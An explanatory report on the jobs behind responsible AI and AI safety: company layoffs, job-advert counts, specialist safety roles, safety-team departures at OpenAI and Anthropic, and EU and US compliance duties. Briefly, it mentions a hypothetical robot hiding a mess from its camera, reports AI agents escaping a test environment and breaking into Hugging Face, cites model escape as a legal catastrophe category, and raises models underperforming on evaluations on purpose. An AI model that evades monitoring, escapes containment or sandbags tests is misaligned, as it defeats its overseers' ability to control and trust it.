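Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team in March 2023. Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs raise new alarms about how platforms protect users* (2023), which reprints CNN's coverage, says the team helped employees developing products apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft replied that it still had "hundreds of people working on these issues", some of them in newer dedicated teams that had grown. The statement does not distinguish full-time specialists from people with other main duties. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review has nine authors,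 five of whom work in Microsoft's research division.

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In early 2023, Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", a goal that disadvantaged ethics specialists who were not engineers. In November 2023, the company broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure.

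Both Google and Meta therefore moved some of this work closer to the people who build models. Ethics workers had wanted something like this. Several told Ali and colleagues that their advice was most useful while a product was still an idea, and that teams too often came to them just before launch. But an employee who joins a product team also takes on its deadlines, and may report to a manager whose promotion depends on meeting them. Both companies have since reorganised their AI divisions, so the staff may have moved again.

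### More procedures, few resources

Despite these closures, studies published since 2023 mostly describe an occupation that is becoming better organised. Deng and colleagues found reports of established procedures for fairness testing, oversight boards with members from several departments, and dedicated posts for engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. At some companies, managers now judge certain employees partly on the documentation they produce for evaluating models. Employees used to produce such documentation mostly on their own initiative, and they usually got little credit for it.

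More than 120 of the 161 studies also mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many describe jobs with little security and teams that are badly understaffed, particularly in design and policy. Practitioners often cite existing or expected laws to win support from their managers, but some fear that without enough time the work will be reduced to box-ticking.

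A company can write procedures and hand them to product teams while at the same time closing the central team that argued for them. Like the interviews with trust and safety workers, these studies may miss people who lost their jobs and left, which would make the recovery look stronger than it is. The figure of 120 is also limited because it counts papers that mention a problem, not companies that have it. Several papers may draw on employees of the same large company, and only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia.

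### Counting skills in job adverts

In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (2025), Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues tried to measure employers' demand for ethics and governance skills. They searched 4.46 million US adverts for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023, drawn from Lightcast's collection, for 30 ethics keywords and 58 governance keywords. They found an ethics skill in 388,107 adverts, a governance skill in 367,439, and both in 114,913. About 641,000 adverts, or 14% of the total, had at least one of the two.

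According to Wiese and colleagues, the share of AI job adverts listing ethics or governance skills rose from about 6% in 2018 to about 10% in 2023. Those percentages probably refer to ethics and governance separately, since adverts listing either make up 14% over the whole period. The share rose partly because other AI adverts declined after 2022. The total number of AI adverts nearly doubled by 2022 and then fell almost to its 2018 level in 2023, while adverts listing ethics or governance skills held up better.

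To find the skills that set these jobs apart, Wiese and colleagues used the location quotient, which researchers normally use to measure how concentrated an industry is in a region. They divided the share of AI governance adverts that list a skill by the share of all job adverts that list it. A result above 1 means that the skill is more common in governance adverts than in adverts generally.

In a hypothetical job market with 1,000 adverts, 50 adverts, or 5%, list risk management as a skill. Forty of the 1,000 are for AI governance jobs, and ten of those, or 25%, list it. The location quotient is 25% divided by 5%, or 5. If only two of the 40 listed it, the quotient would be 1, and the skill would be no more typical of AI governance than of work in general.

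Wiese and colleagues grouped individual skills into broader categories and listed those most characteristic of each field.

| On both lists | Ethics list only | Governance list only |
|---|---|---|
| Business leadership | Business intelligence | Business analysis |
| Business management | Business strategy | Business communications and operations |
| Financial regulation | Cybersecurity | Data management |
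| Policy analysis | Educational technology | Environmental management and regulation |
| Legal compliance | Financial modelling | Financial management |
| Risk management | Intelligence analysis | Human resources and people management |
| | Scientific and medical research | Product development; programme and project management |

Employers seem to want more research and technical skill for ethics roles, and more ability to run projects and manage people for governance roles. This fits the difference between testing a model for bias and making sure a company has approved it properly. However, the lists leave out the quotients, so a reader cannot tell whether a skill's quotient was just above 1 or as high as 10.

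The comparison with all US jobs causes a bigger problem. Suppose the imaginary market contains 100 AI adverts of every kind, and 25 of them ask for risk management. Governance adverts then ask for it exactly as often as other AI adverts, yet their quotient is still 5, because the comparison includes the other 900 adverts, which are for nurses, drivers and other workers outside AI. Some results are also circular. Wiese and colleagues give "compliance" and "risk management" as examples of their governance terms, so adverts they selected with those terms were bound to show a high demand for both.

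Such broad terms also inflate the totals. A bank's advert for a data scientist to build fraud models could count towards AI governance if it listed compliance among the skills, even if the person hired would never oversee an AI system. The environmental categories on the governance list suggest that this happened, since some of those employers were probably worried about pollution rules. The filter for AI jobs was also broad and included automation and DevOps, which combines software development with its day-to-day operation. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully separate specialists from people with a marginal interest in the subject. Their contract with the data provider prevents them from publishing the full keyword lists, so other researchers cannot repeat the count without the broad terms.

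Wiese and colleagues' figures for individual occupations are not reliable enough to use. The paper lists the five occupations with the highest share of ethics adverts and the five with the highest share of governance adverts. Computer and information research scientists lead the first list and financial specialists the second, but the five percentages are identical on both lists, to two decimal places and in the same order. At least one set is almost certainly a copying error, and readers cannot tell which from the paper.

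### Why another count is ten times smaller

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, published a much lower figure in June 2025. It searched AI job adverts for phrases such as "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". Across 22 countries, the average share of AI adverts that contained such a phrase rose from nearly zero in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025. The US share was about 1%. Legal jobs there had the highest share at 3.5%, followed by banking and finance and by research and development, both at 2.3%. Technology jobs generally had lower shares.

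Wiese and colleagues found ethics or governance skills in roughly 10% of US AI adverts in 2023, while Hiring Lab found explicit mentions in 1% two years later. The main reason for the gap is almost certainly the choice of keywords. If an insurer advertises for a data scientist who knows privacy law, Wiese and colleagues' method could count the advert, while Hiring Lab's would ignore it unless it also contained one of the phrases it searched for. Both would probably count an advert for a responsible AI lead. The studies also used different definitions of an AI job and different collections of adverts, which could widen or narrow the gap. The dates cannot explain the gap, because Hiring Lab's share was growing and would have been even lower in 2023.

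Hiring Lab's figure is the better starting point for estimating how many people do this work as their main job, but it is probably too high. This is because an employer can mention its commitment to responsible AI in an advert for a salesperson. The phrase "AI safety" may also bring in safety engineers, whose work differs from that of an ethics owner. Wiese and colleagues' figure is more useful to a university that wants to know how many of its computing graduates might need some knowledge of privacy or compliance.

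Hiring Lab also found no correlation across countries between the strength of AI regulation and the share of responsible AI adverts. The Netherlands had a high share, at 1.7%, despite limited regulation on the measure used, while Britain had stricter rules and a middling share. Hiring Lab suggests that reputation may matter as much as law, or more. This finding and the accounts in Deng and colleagues' review of practitioners using regulation to win support can both be true. Multinational companies often post the same advert in several countries, so a European law may also affect hiring in the United States. A modest effect would also be easy to miss with only 22 countries.

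Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has more recent figures, though none specifically for responsible AI. In 2025, 2.6% of US job adverts asked for AI skills, and the report's state figures imply a national total of about 995,000 such adverts. If Hiring Lab's 1% applied to them, around 10,000 would mention responsible AI or a related phrase. This estimate is rough because the two companies define AI jobs differently.

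Searches for those phrases also miss people who take on the work within an older occupation. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analysed 1,143 US adverts for privacy jobs from summer 2025. Of these, 51% mentioned AI, although some employers may have done so only because they sell it. Only 68 job titles, about 6%, included "AI". Some employers had added it to an existing post, so that a "Global Privacy Counsel" became a "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Yener and colleagues searched for privacy jobs, so their results don't show how many separate AI governance posts exist elsewhere. But a privacy lawyer with the longer title could well review a lending model's approval rates at a company that has never advertised for a responsible AI specialist.

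## How machine-learning safety engineering became an occupation

Companies created responsible AI jobs after embarrassing failures of their own software. Alignment research began with concern about machines that nobody had built yet, and for years it needed very few engineers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 under another name, mostly employed people to work on mathematics and philosophy. One question they could study without writing software was whether a perfectly rational agent would let its operators switch it off.

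In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated worries about AI as faults that an ordinary learning system could have. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking them, or might cover up a mess so that its camera no longer detects it. Engineers can simulate either fault on a small scale and test remedies. Around the same time, OpenAI and DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014, formed small safety teams to do this kind of work.

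In 2017 the two teams published a joint experiment in which they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a move that is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second model learned from those choices to score the robot's attempts, and the robot practised until its scores rose. About 900 choices were enough, which took less than an hour. OpenAI later used the same method on language models, and it became a standard step in making chatbots follow instructions. The safety team's technique was now part of a commercial product, and someone had to maintain it.

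### Jones's argument for engineers

A few people could write all the software for the backflip experiment, but experiments on large language models needed far more engineering, as Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021). Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic that year, and Jones wrote that its safety work was "limited by a shortage of great engineers".

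The argument starts with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Jones thought GPT-3 might not be an existential threat itself but could already have some of the faults of a dangerous successor. Researchers could therefore look for those faults and test fixes, where previously they could only make predictions. But such experiments run on custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety knew how to work with programs that large, because theoretical work had never required it.

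Jones also thought the usual division of labour between researchers and engineers no longer held. In an older kind of laboratory, a researcher writes a rough prototype and hands it to engineers, who rebuild it properly. With a large language model, even the prototype takes serious engineering. Jones pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that the company's programs use to communicate.

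Readers could test themselves by asking whether, given a few weeks, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. Jones named only two firm requirements: being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. Experience of distributed systems and the ability to read research papers were useful but not required. The advertisement Jones placed on a mailing list for women in machine learning described contributions of this kind as "what all our research reduces to".

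Jones was recruiting for an employer, so the claim of a shortage calls for caution. Readers commenting on *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* discussed a training course at Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs alignment experiments. Redwood had received 500 applications for 30 places. Its applicants wanted to learn skills that Anthropic expected people to have already, so their number doesn't refute Jones. But Anthropic also narrowed its choice of candidates by requiring staff to work in person. One reader wrote from Ukraine to ask about remote work, and another, an experienced engineer with a child to look after, could work only part time from home.

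Another reader asked why the work would reduce risk overall, when OpenAI had plausibly increased it. Jones does not answer this in the post. The skills Jones asks for are also the ones a company needs to make its models more capable, and an engineer who speeds up training by a fifth does so for every team. Jones gives good reasons to believe that safety experiments need engineers, but whether engineers make the world safer by joining a frontier AI company depends on what else the company does with their work.

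Ought's *AI safety needs great product builders* (2022) accepted Jones's claim and extended it to designers, product managers and web developers. The main shortage seems to have changed since then. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering alignment research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations most lacked senior researchers who could supervise others.

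Jones's test is also a weaker measure of an applicant's own ability than it was in 2021, because applicants can now ask an AI agent for the PyTorch fix. Some teams told MATS that they were moving towards agents that write entire features unaided. Experienced engineers get more out of these agents because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it.

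### How the work divided

Jones was writing for a company with no product to sell. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The companies then had to protect the general public, and governments were asking how they would do it. Several kinds of specialist replaced the all-round safety engineer.

Evaluation jobs multiplied after companies promised to test for particular dangers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic's comments on a Californian report about AI, the policy covers how the company assesses models for misuse and autonomy risks, and which results trigger stronger safety and security measures. Anthropic also publishes test results with every major release, so keeping its promise requires new work several times a year.

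In a week, an evaluations engineer might write 20 new hacking tasks, run a model on them and write up the results. Much of the skill lies in examining the failures. Suppose the model solves nine tasks, but the test software crashes during four of the others. The model might be able to solve 13. If the company had decided to add protections once a model could solve 12, an engineer who didn't check the failures would have let the company release this one without them.

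Red teamers attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave. They need only one method that works, whereas an evaluation estimates how often the model misbehaves under set conditions. In a week, a red teamer therefore produces a short list of successful attacks, with the conversations that prove them and a judgement of how serious each one is. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test their systems before release. After that, red teaming was a standing duty that required permanent staff.

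Mass public use created the first safeguards jobs. Demand for them probably rose again in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company added stricter protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in its policy. By the end of a week, a safeguards engineer has often retrained a classifier and measured its mistakes. These mistakes are hard to eliminate because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose users hold ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Analysts cannot read all of these carefully, so the engineer might add a slower, more accurate model to recheck them.

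Preparedness is OpenAI's term for working out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and, if so, what protections it would need. The company announced a Preparedness team in October 2023 and a written framework two months later. Preparedness specialists may spend a productive week writing arguments and no code. They write threat models, step-by-step accounts of how someone might use a model to cause harm, for example by making a pathogen. They then choose which steps the evaluations should cover and help judge whether the results allow a release.

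This judgement can be rushed. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated framework. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to find out what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

Interpretability jobs grew more out of a research result than out of any incident or promise. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. In 2023 Anthropic's team reported a method that sorted those numbers into recognisable concepts in a tiny model, and in May 2024 the team reported finding millions of such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. To use the method, engineers record the model's internal activity over an enormous amount of text,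 shuffle the records and train a second network on them. A commercial model produces too many records to fit on one machine, so an interpretability engineer might spend a week finding a faster way to shuffle them. The engineer might also spend a week building a page where researchers can look up which passages activate a particular concept.

The British government began hiring similar people in 2023. That spring it set up a taskforce with £100 million. In November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute. Several frontier AI companies agreed at the summit that governments should test their models before release. The institute's engineers produce test results for ministers and developers. They also write software, such as the evaluation program Inspect, which has been free for anyone to use since May 2024.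 Developers decide what access to give and when, so government testers may have to schedule their work around a company's launch date.

Companies group these specialisms differently. During Elon Musk's legal fight with OpenAI, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He said the safety systems team handled guardrails and evaluations, while separate teams covered preparedness, alignment, investigations and the written rules for how models should behave.

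### Research jobs and production jobs

According to the MATS interviews, frontier AI companies also divide safety work between research and production staff. Research staff test new ideas for making models safer, and production staff build the ideas that work into models that customers use. Both write a lot of code, so this division differs from the older one between researchers and engineers, which Jones thought was dissolving. Anthropic could hardly have divided its work this way in 2021, when it had no product.

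A hypothetical example shows why production engineering is a separate job from research. A researcher finds that 5,000 extra training examples cut the rate at which a model helps with dangerous chemistry from 4% to 1%, which would make a good paper. When a production engineer adds the same examples to the company's full training programme, the model starts refusing some ordinary homework questions and gets slightly worse at coding. The engineer tries fewer examples, rewrites those that resemble homework and trains again. After three weeks, the rate of dangerous help is 1.5%, slightly higher than the researcher achieved, but the other scores have recovered and the company can release the model.

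Outsiders can study a little of this work, although MATS says that nobody can do so outside a frontier AI company. Anyone can retrain an open model and check whether its coding has suffered, but outsiders cannot see a company's training data, internal tests or customer complaints, and these determine which compromises are acceptable. The work also requires senior software skills that usually take years in industry to acquire. Companies therefore tend to fill production posts with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Former fellows have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they know a subject such as language-model evaluation or are strongly committed to the company's mission.

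The evidence for this is thin in places. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many of the 23 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies. MATS also wanted to learn how to prepare its own fellows for jobs, so it had less reason to look at engineers who come from elsewhere in the technology industry.

Some production jobs are open to those engineers. OpenAI's *Analytics Engineer, Safety Systems* maintains the company's main safety datasets and the dashboards managers use for product decisions, for a salary of $210,000 to $260,000 plus shares. Applicants need at least five years in data work, strong skills in the database language SQL and a record of business results, preferably in fields such as finance, sales or customer support. Trust and safety experience is a bonus, and alignment research is not required. An analyst from a bank could be a stronger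 candidate than someone who had spent a year on alignment experiments.

### Closed teams, resignations and firings

Safety teams at frontier AI companies often don't last long, and the changes at OpenAI have been the most public. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could control systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research (Fortune, 2024).

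Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products and called for "cultural change", according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI announced a new safety committee less than ten days after the Superalignment team closed. Kolter, who became the committee's chair, has since said that other teams do some of the research that Superalignment used to do.

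How much of the research survived is hard to establish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year. He said they were "being increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond. His figures are one critic's estimate and are not comparable with Kolter's 200, which includes people who build guardrails for today's chatbots. OpenAI could have hired many more safety staff overall while losing about half of those working on AGI safety.

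OpenAI broke up another team, AGI Readiness, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), part of its work passed to the company's new chief economist, and Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, which mattered less to alignment research than the team's name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, says that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* adds that the team was also meant to keep the company's operations consistent with that mission. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* nevertheless took it for the apparent successor to Superalignment. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams.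 Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and said he would support the mission by studying how the world will change, but he resigned in July.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026. Dave Orr holds the broader post of head of safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* read Sharma's farewell letter as suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles. Sharma did write that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, and he named no decision he thought Anthropic had got wrong. His letter is therefore better evidence of the strain of the job than of misconduct by Anthropic. According to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*, he also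 warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and planned to move back to Britain and work on poetry.

Another researcher later left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its scaling policy and its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

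In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left the company, which he had joined as a safety analyst in 2021. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left that summer.

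The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied the report. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating it and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times did not withdraw the story. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring, saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (quoted in CTech).

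Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological risk and cyber risk. They disagree mainly about whether the result still counts as a team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job but objected that no single team now saw the risks as a whole. This could matter when a model comes just under the threshold in both biology and hacking, because each specialist might approve it while someone looking at both results would hesitate. OpenAI says that all these leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, who would have to look at both results on top of the job's other duties.

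In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

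Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI has not said which information the three allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether they broke a reasonable rule or whether the company used a rule to get rid of them. Safety staff who deal with outside evaluators will need to know which information it was, because they have to decide what to share whenever an evaluator asks a question.

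## What AI compliance work consists of

AI compliance staff are employed to share information with outsiders, while OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed was partly about what safety staff may share. Most compliance staff work for companies that buy AI and don't train their own models.

### Following one system through the steps

Imagine a supermarket chain with shops in several EU countries. It receives 40,000 job applications a year, and its personnel department wants to buy a program that scores each applicant from 0 to 100.

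The compliance officer first enters the program in an inventory, a list of the company's AI systems and the person responsible for each. Software can suggest entries by searching purchase records and the accounts that staff log in to. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) built its own tool, which catalogues every internal and client project, according to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Somebody still has to decide what counts as one system. If shop managers start using the recruitment program's scores to choose whom to promote, its entry remains correct, but nobody has examined the second use.

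The program then gets a risk category, which determines how much scrutiny it receives. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment tools such as CV-sorting software as high-risk, according to the European Commission. Governance software usually relies on a questionnaire and flags the program if somebody ticks "recruitment". Companies can add their own categories, as BCG does for some uses that involve children. Predicting how people will use the program's scores is harder. The personnel department might write that the program "helps organise applications" and get a lower category, even though its recruiters will read only the 50 highest-scoring applications.

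The officer then chooses controls, which are measures that reduce a risk or reveal a failure. The software's list of controls will include human oversight because the Act requires it for high-risk systems. Suppose the chain decides that a recruiter must confirm every rejection. A recruiter with 300 rejections to confirm in an hour has 12 seconds for each, so the control protects hardly anyone. The officer might do better to ask for 20 careful reviews a day, chosen at random, plus a review of every applicant close to the cut-off.

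A testing program can compare the scores of older and younger applicants in seconds, but a person has to choose which applicants to include in the test. The seller may have tested its product on American office workers, while the chain is hiring night staff in Poland. The sample may also be too small. If the test includes ten people over 60 and the product shortlists three of them, compared with 40% of everyone else, one more person would close the gap. The officer can truthfully record that the test found no significant difference, but a test that small could miss a real one.

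Ethnic bias is harder to test for, because European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. A 2026 amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, allows companies that provide or use any kind of AI to process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the new provision does not require them to look for bias.

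The documentation covers the program's purpose, its data, its test results and the uses to avoid. BCG's tool can export project documents from its records, and a language model could draft the rest. The officer has to check that the text describes the version the chain runs. A copy of the seller's brochure would not help a recruiter who wants to know whether the scores are reliable for someone with a five-year gap in their CV.

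Software can send the finished file to the right manager and block the launch until every field is filled in. At Mastercard, any use of AI that might be high-risk goes to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. Whoever approves the supermarket's program has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and by then the chain may have signed a three-year contract. The approver may be tempted to allow the launch on condition that somebody finishes the bias test by spring, and may then forget to check.

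Once the program is running, software logs the scores and sends an alert when they shift. Somebody has to decide how large a shift should trigger the alert. Suppose the software compares the gap between men's and women's scores with the previous month's gap, and sends an alert if it has changed by five points. A gap that widens by two points a month will grow by 24 points in a year without triggering an alert.

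Then a rejected applicant complains that the program marks down anyone who has taken parental leave. The software opens a case, starts a countdown to any legal deadline and fills in half the form. The officer must decide whether this is a single mistake or a serious incident that the chain has to report. The Commission's guidance on serious incidents was still a draft when the Future of Privacy Forum described it in summer 2026. The chain could also report the incident on time and still leave the program unchanged.

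The software dates each record and links it to the duties it helps to meet, so one test result can help show compliance with several laws. An auditor will ask for a sample of these records. Minutes of 12 monthly oversight meetings prove only that people met. They are better evidence if the April minutes record that the chain made the seller remove the penalty for parental leave and the May test results confirm that the penalty is gone.

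Even careless record-keeping has some value, because the chain can use the inventory to find which shops to call if the seller announces a fault. But companies find it hard to tell whether the rest of the work achieves anything. They can easily count completed assessments, but nobody knows how many applicants escaped an unfair rejection. In IAPP's survey, 61% of respondents named a lack of tangible metrics as a difficulty in reporting on AI governance.

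### Laws and standards behind the demand

The supermarket has more time to comply than many career guides suggest. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and guides written before last summer may still give that date. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

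The delay happened mainly because companies did not yet know what to do. According to the European Commission, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies would use to comply and authorities would use to check compliance. Several countries had also not yet named the authorities that will supervise the rules.

Other parts of the Act still took effect in August 2026, including the rules on telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot and the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Companies used to have to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but now they need only support its development.

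| Law or standard | Who it applies to | Main demands | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Companies that provide or use AI in areas such as recruitment, education and border control | Risk assessment, good data, activity logs, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of those models | Transparency and copyright rules; risk assessment and mitigation for models that pose systemic risks | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
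| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers | Nearly the same documents, incident reports within 72 hours, registration of large developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits, among other duties | From 2027; audits from 2028 |
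| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | A method for governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks | Since 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation, voluntarily | A management system for AI that an outside auditor can certify | Since 2023 |

The three state laws matter to only a handful of companies. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer can largely reuse its Californian paperwork in New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). An earlier draft of California's law would have required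 yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

The supermarket is more likely to encounter the two voluntary standards. NIST, the US government's standards institute, offers a method and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42001 goes further by letting a company earn a certificate to show customers. The certificate confirms that the company has a working system for finding and dealing with AI risks, but not that any particular program is safe. The supermarket could therefore buy its recruitment tool from a certified seller and still have the parental leave problem.

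Commercial pressure of this kind may help explain why stricter AI rules were not associated with more job adverts related to responsible AI in Hiring Lab's data. A seller whose biggest customer wants a certificate will hire someone to obtain it, regardless of how strict the rules are.

### When a company writes its own rules

A frontier AI company has to write many of its own rules. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. METR describes these commitments as legally binding in California. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's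 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test once, while one that promises to "assess models appropriately" is almost impossible to catch breaking its promise. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law leaves developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Developers can use that flexibility to drop a test that has become too easy to tell models apart, but they can equally use it to drop one that has become inconvenient.

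The early steps also differ, because a developer's inventory lists models. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* advises companies to include every general-purpose model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified, then estimate the computing used for each, because the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is easier to check than how people will use a recruitment score, but it measures only the scale of training. The definition could therefore include an older, weaker model and exclude a very capable one trained just below the threshold.

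The laws also deal with a different scale of harm. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. An unfair rejection by the supermarket's program falls far below this threshold, even if the program runs on a frontier company's model. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* therefore tells buyers that a developer's safety framework is no substitute for their own risk assessment. It also advises them to record which version of the model they are running, what changed and when.

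Some of a developer's reports are not made public. Every three months, a large developer must send New York's regulator a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally. The EU has its own requirements, and the Commission's AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. A company can write one combined framework instead of a separate one for each government. METR (2025) published a sample framework that marks which passages come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and which from SB 53.

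### One evaluation for researchers and regulators

A frontier company's most important compliance records often come from tests that its researchers would want anyway. Suppose a company needs to know whether its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Evaluations engineers write 100 questions about laboratory mistakes that a beginner would struggle to fix alone. The company's framework says that a score of 50 triggers stricter safeguards. The model scores 38 with a plain instruction and one attempt at each question. It scores 57 when the engineers let it search the internet and choose the best of several attempts.

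A researcher would investigate these results further. They could run the questions on earlier versions of the model to see when the ability appeared, and on a copy without safety training to see whether refusals were lowering the score. They might also check whether the model was doing badly on purpose.

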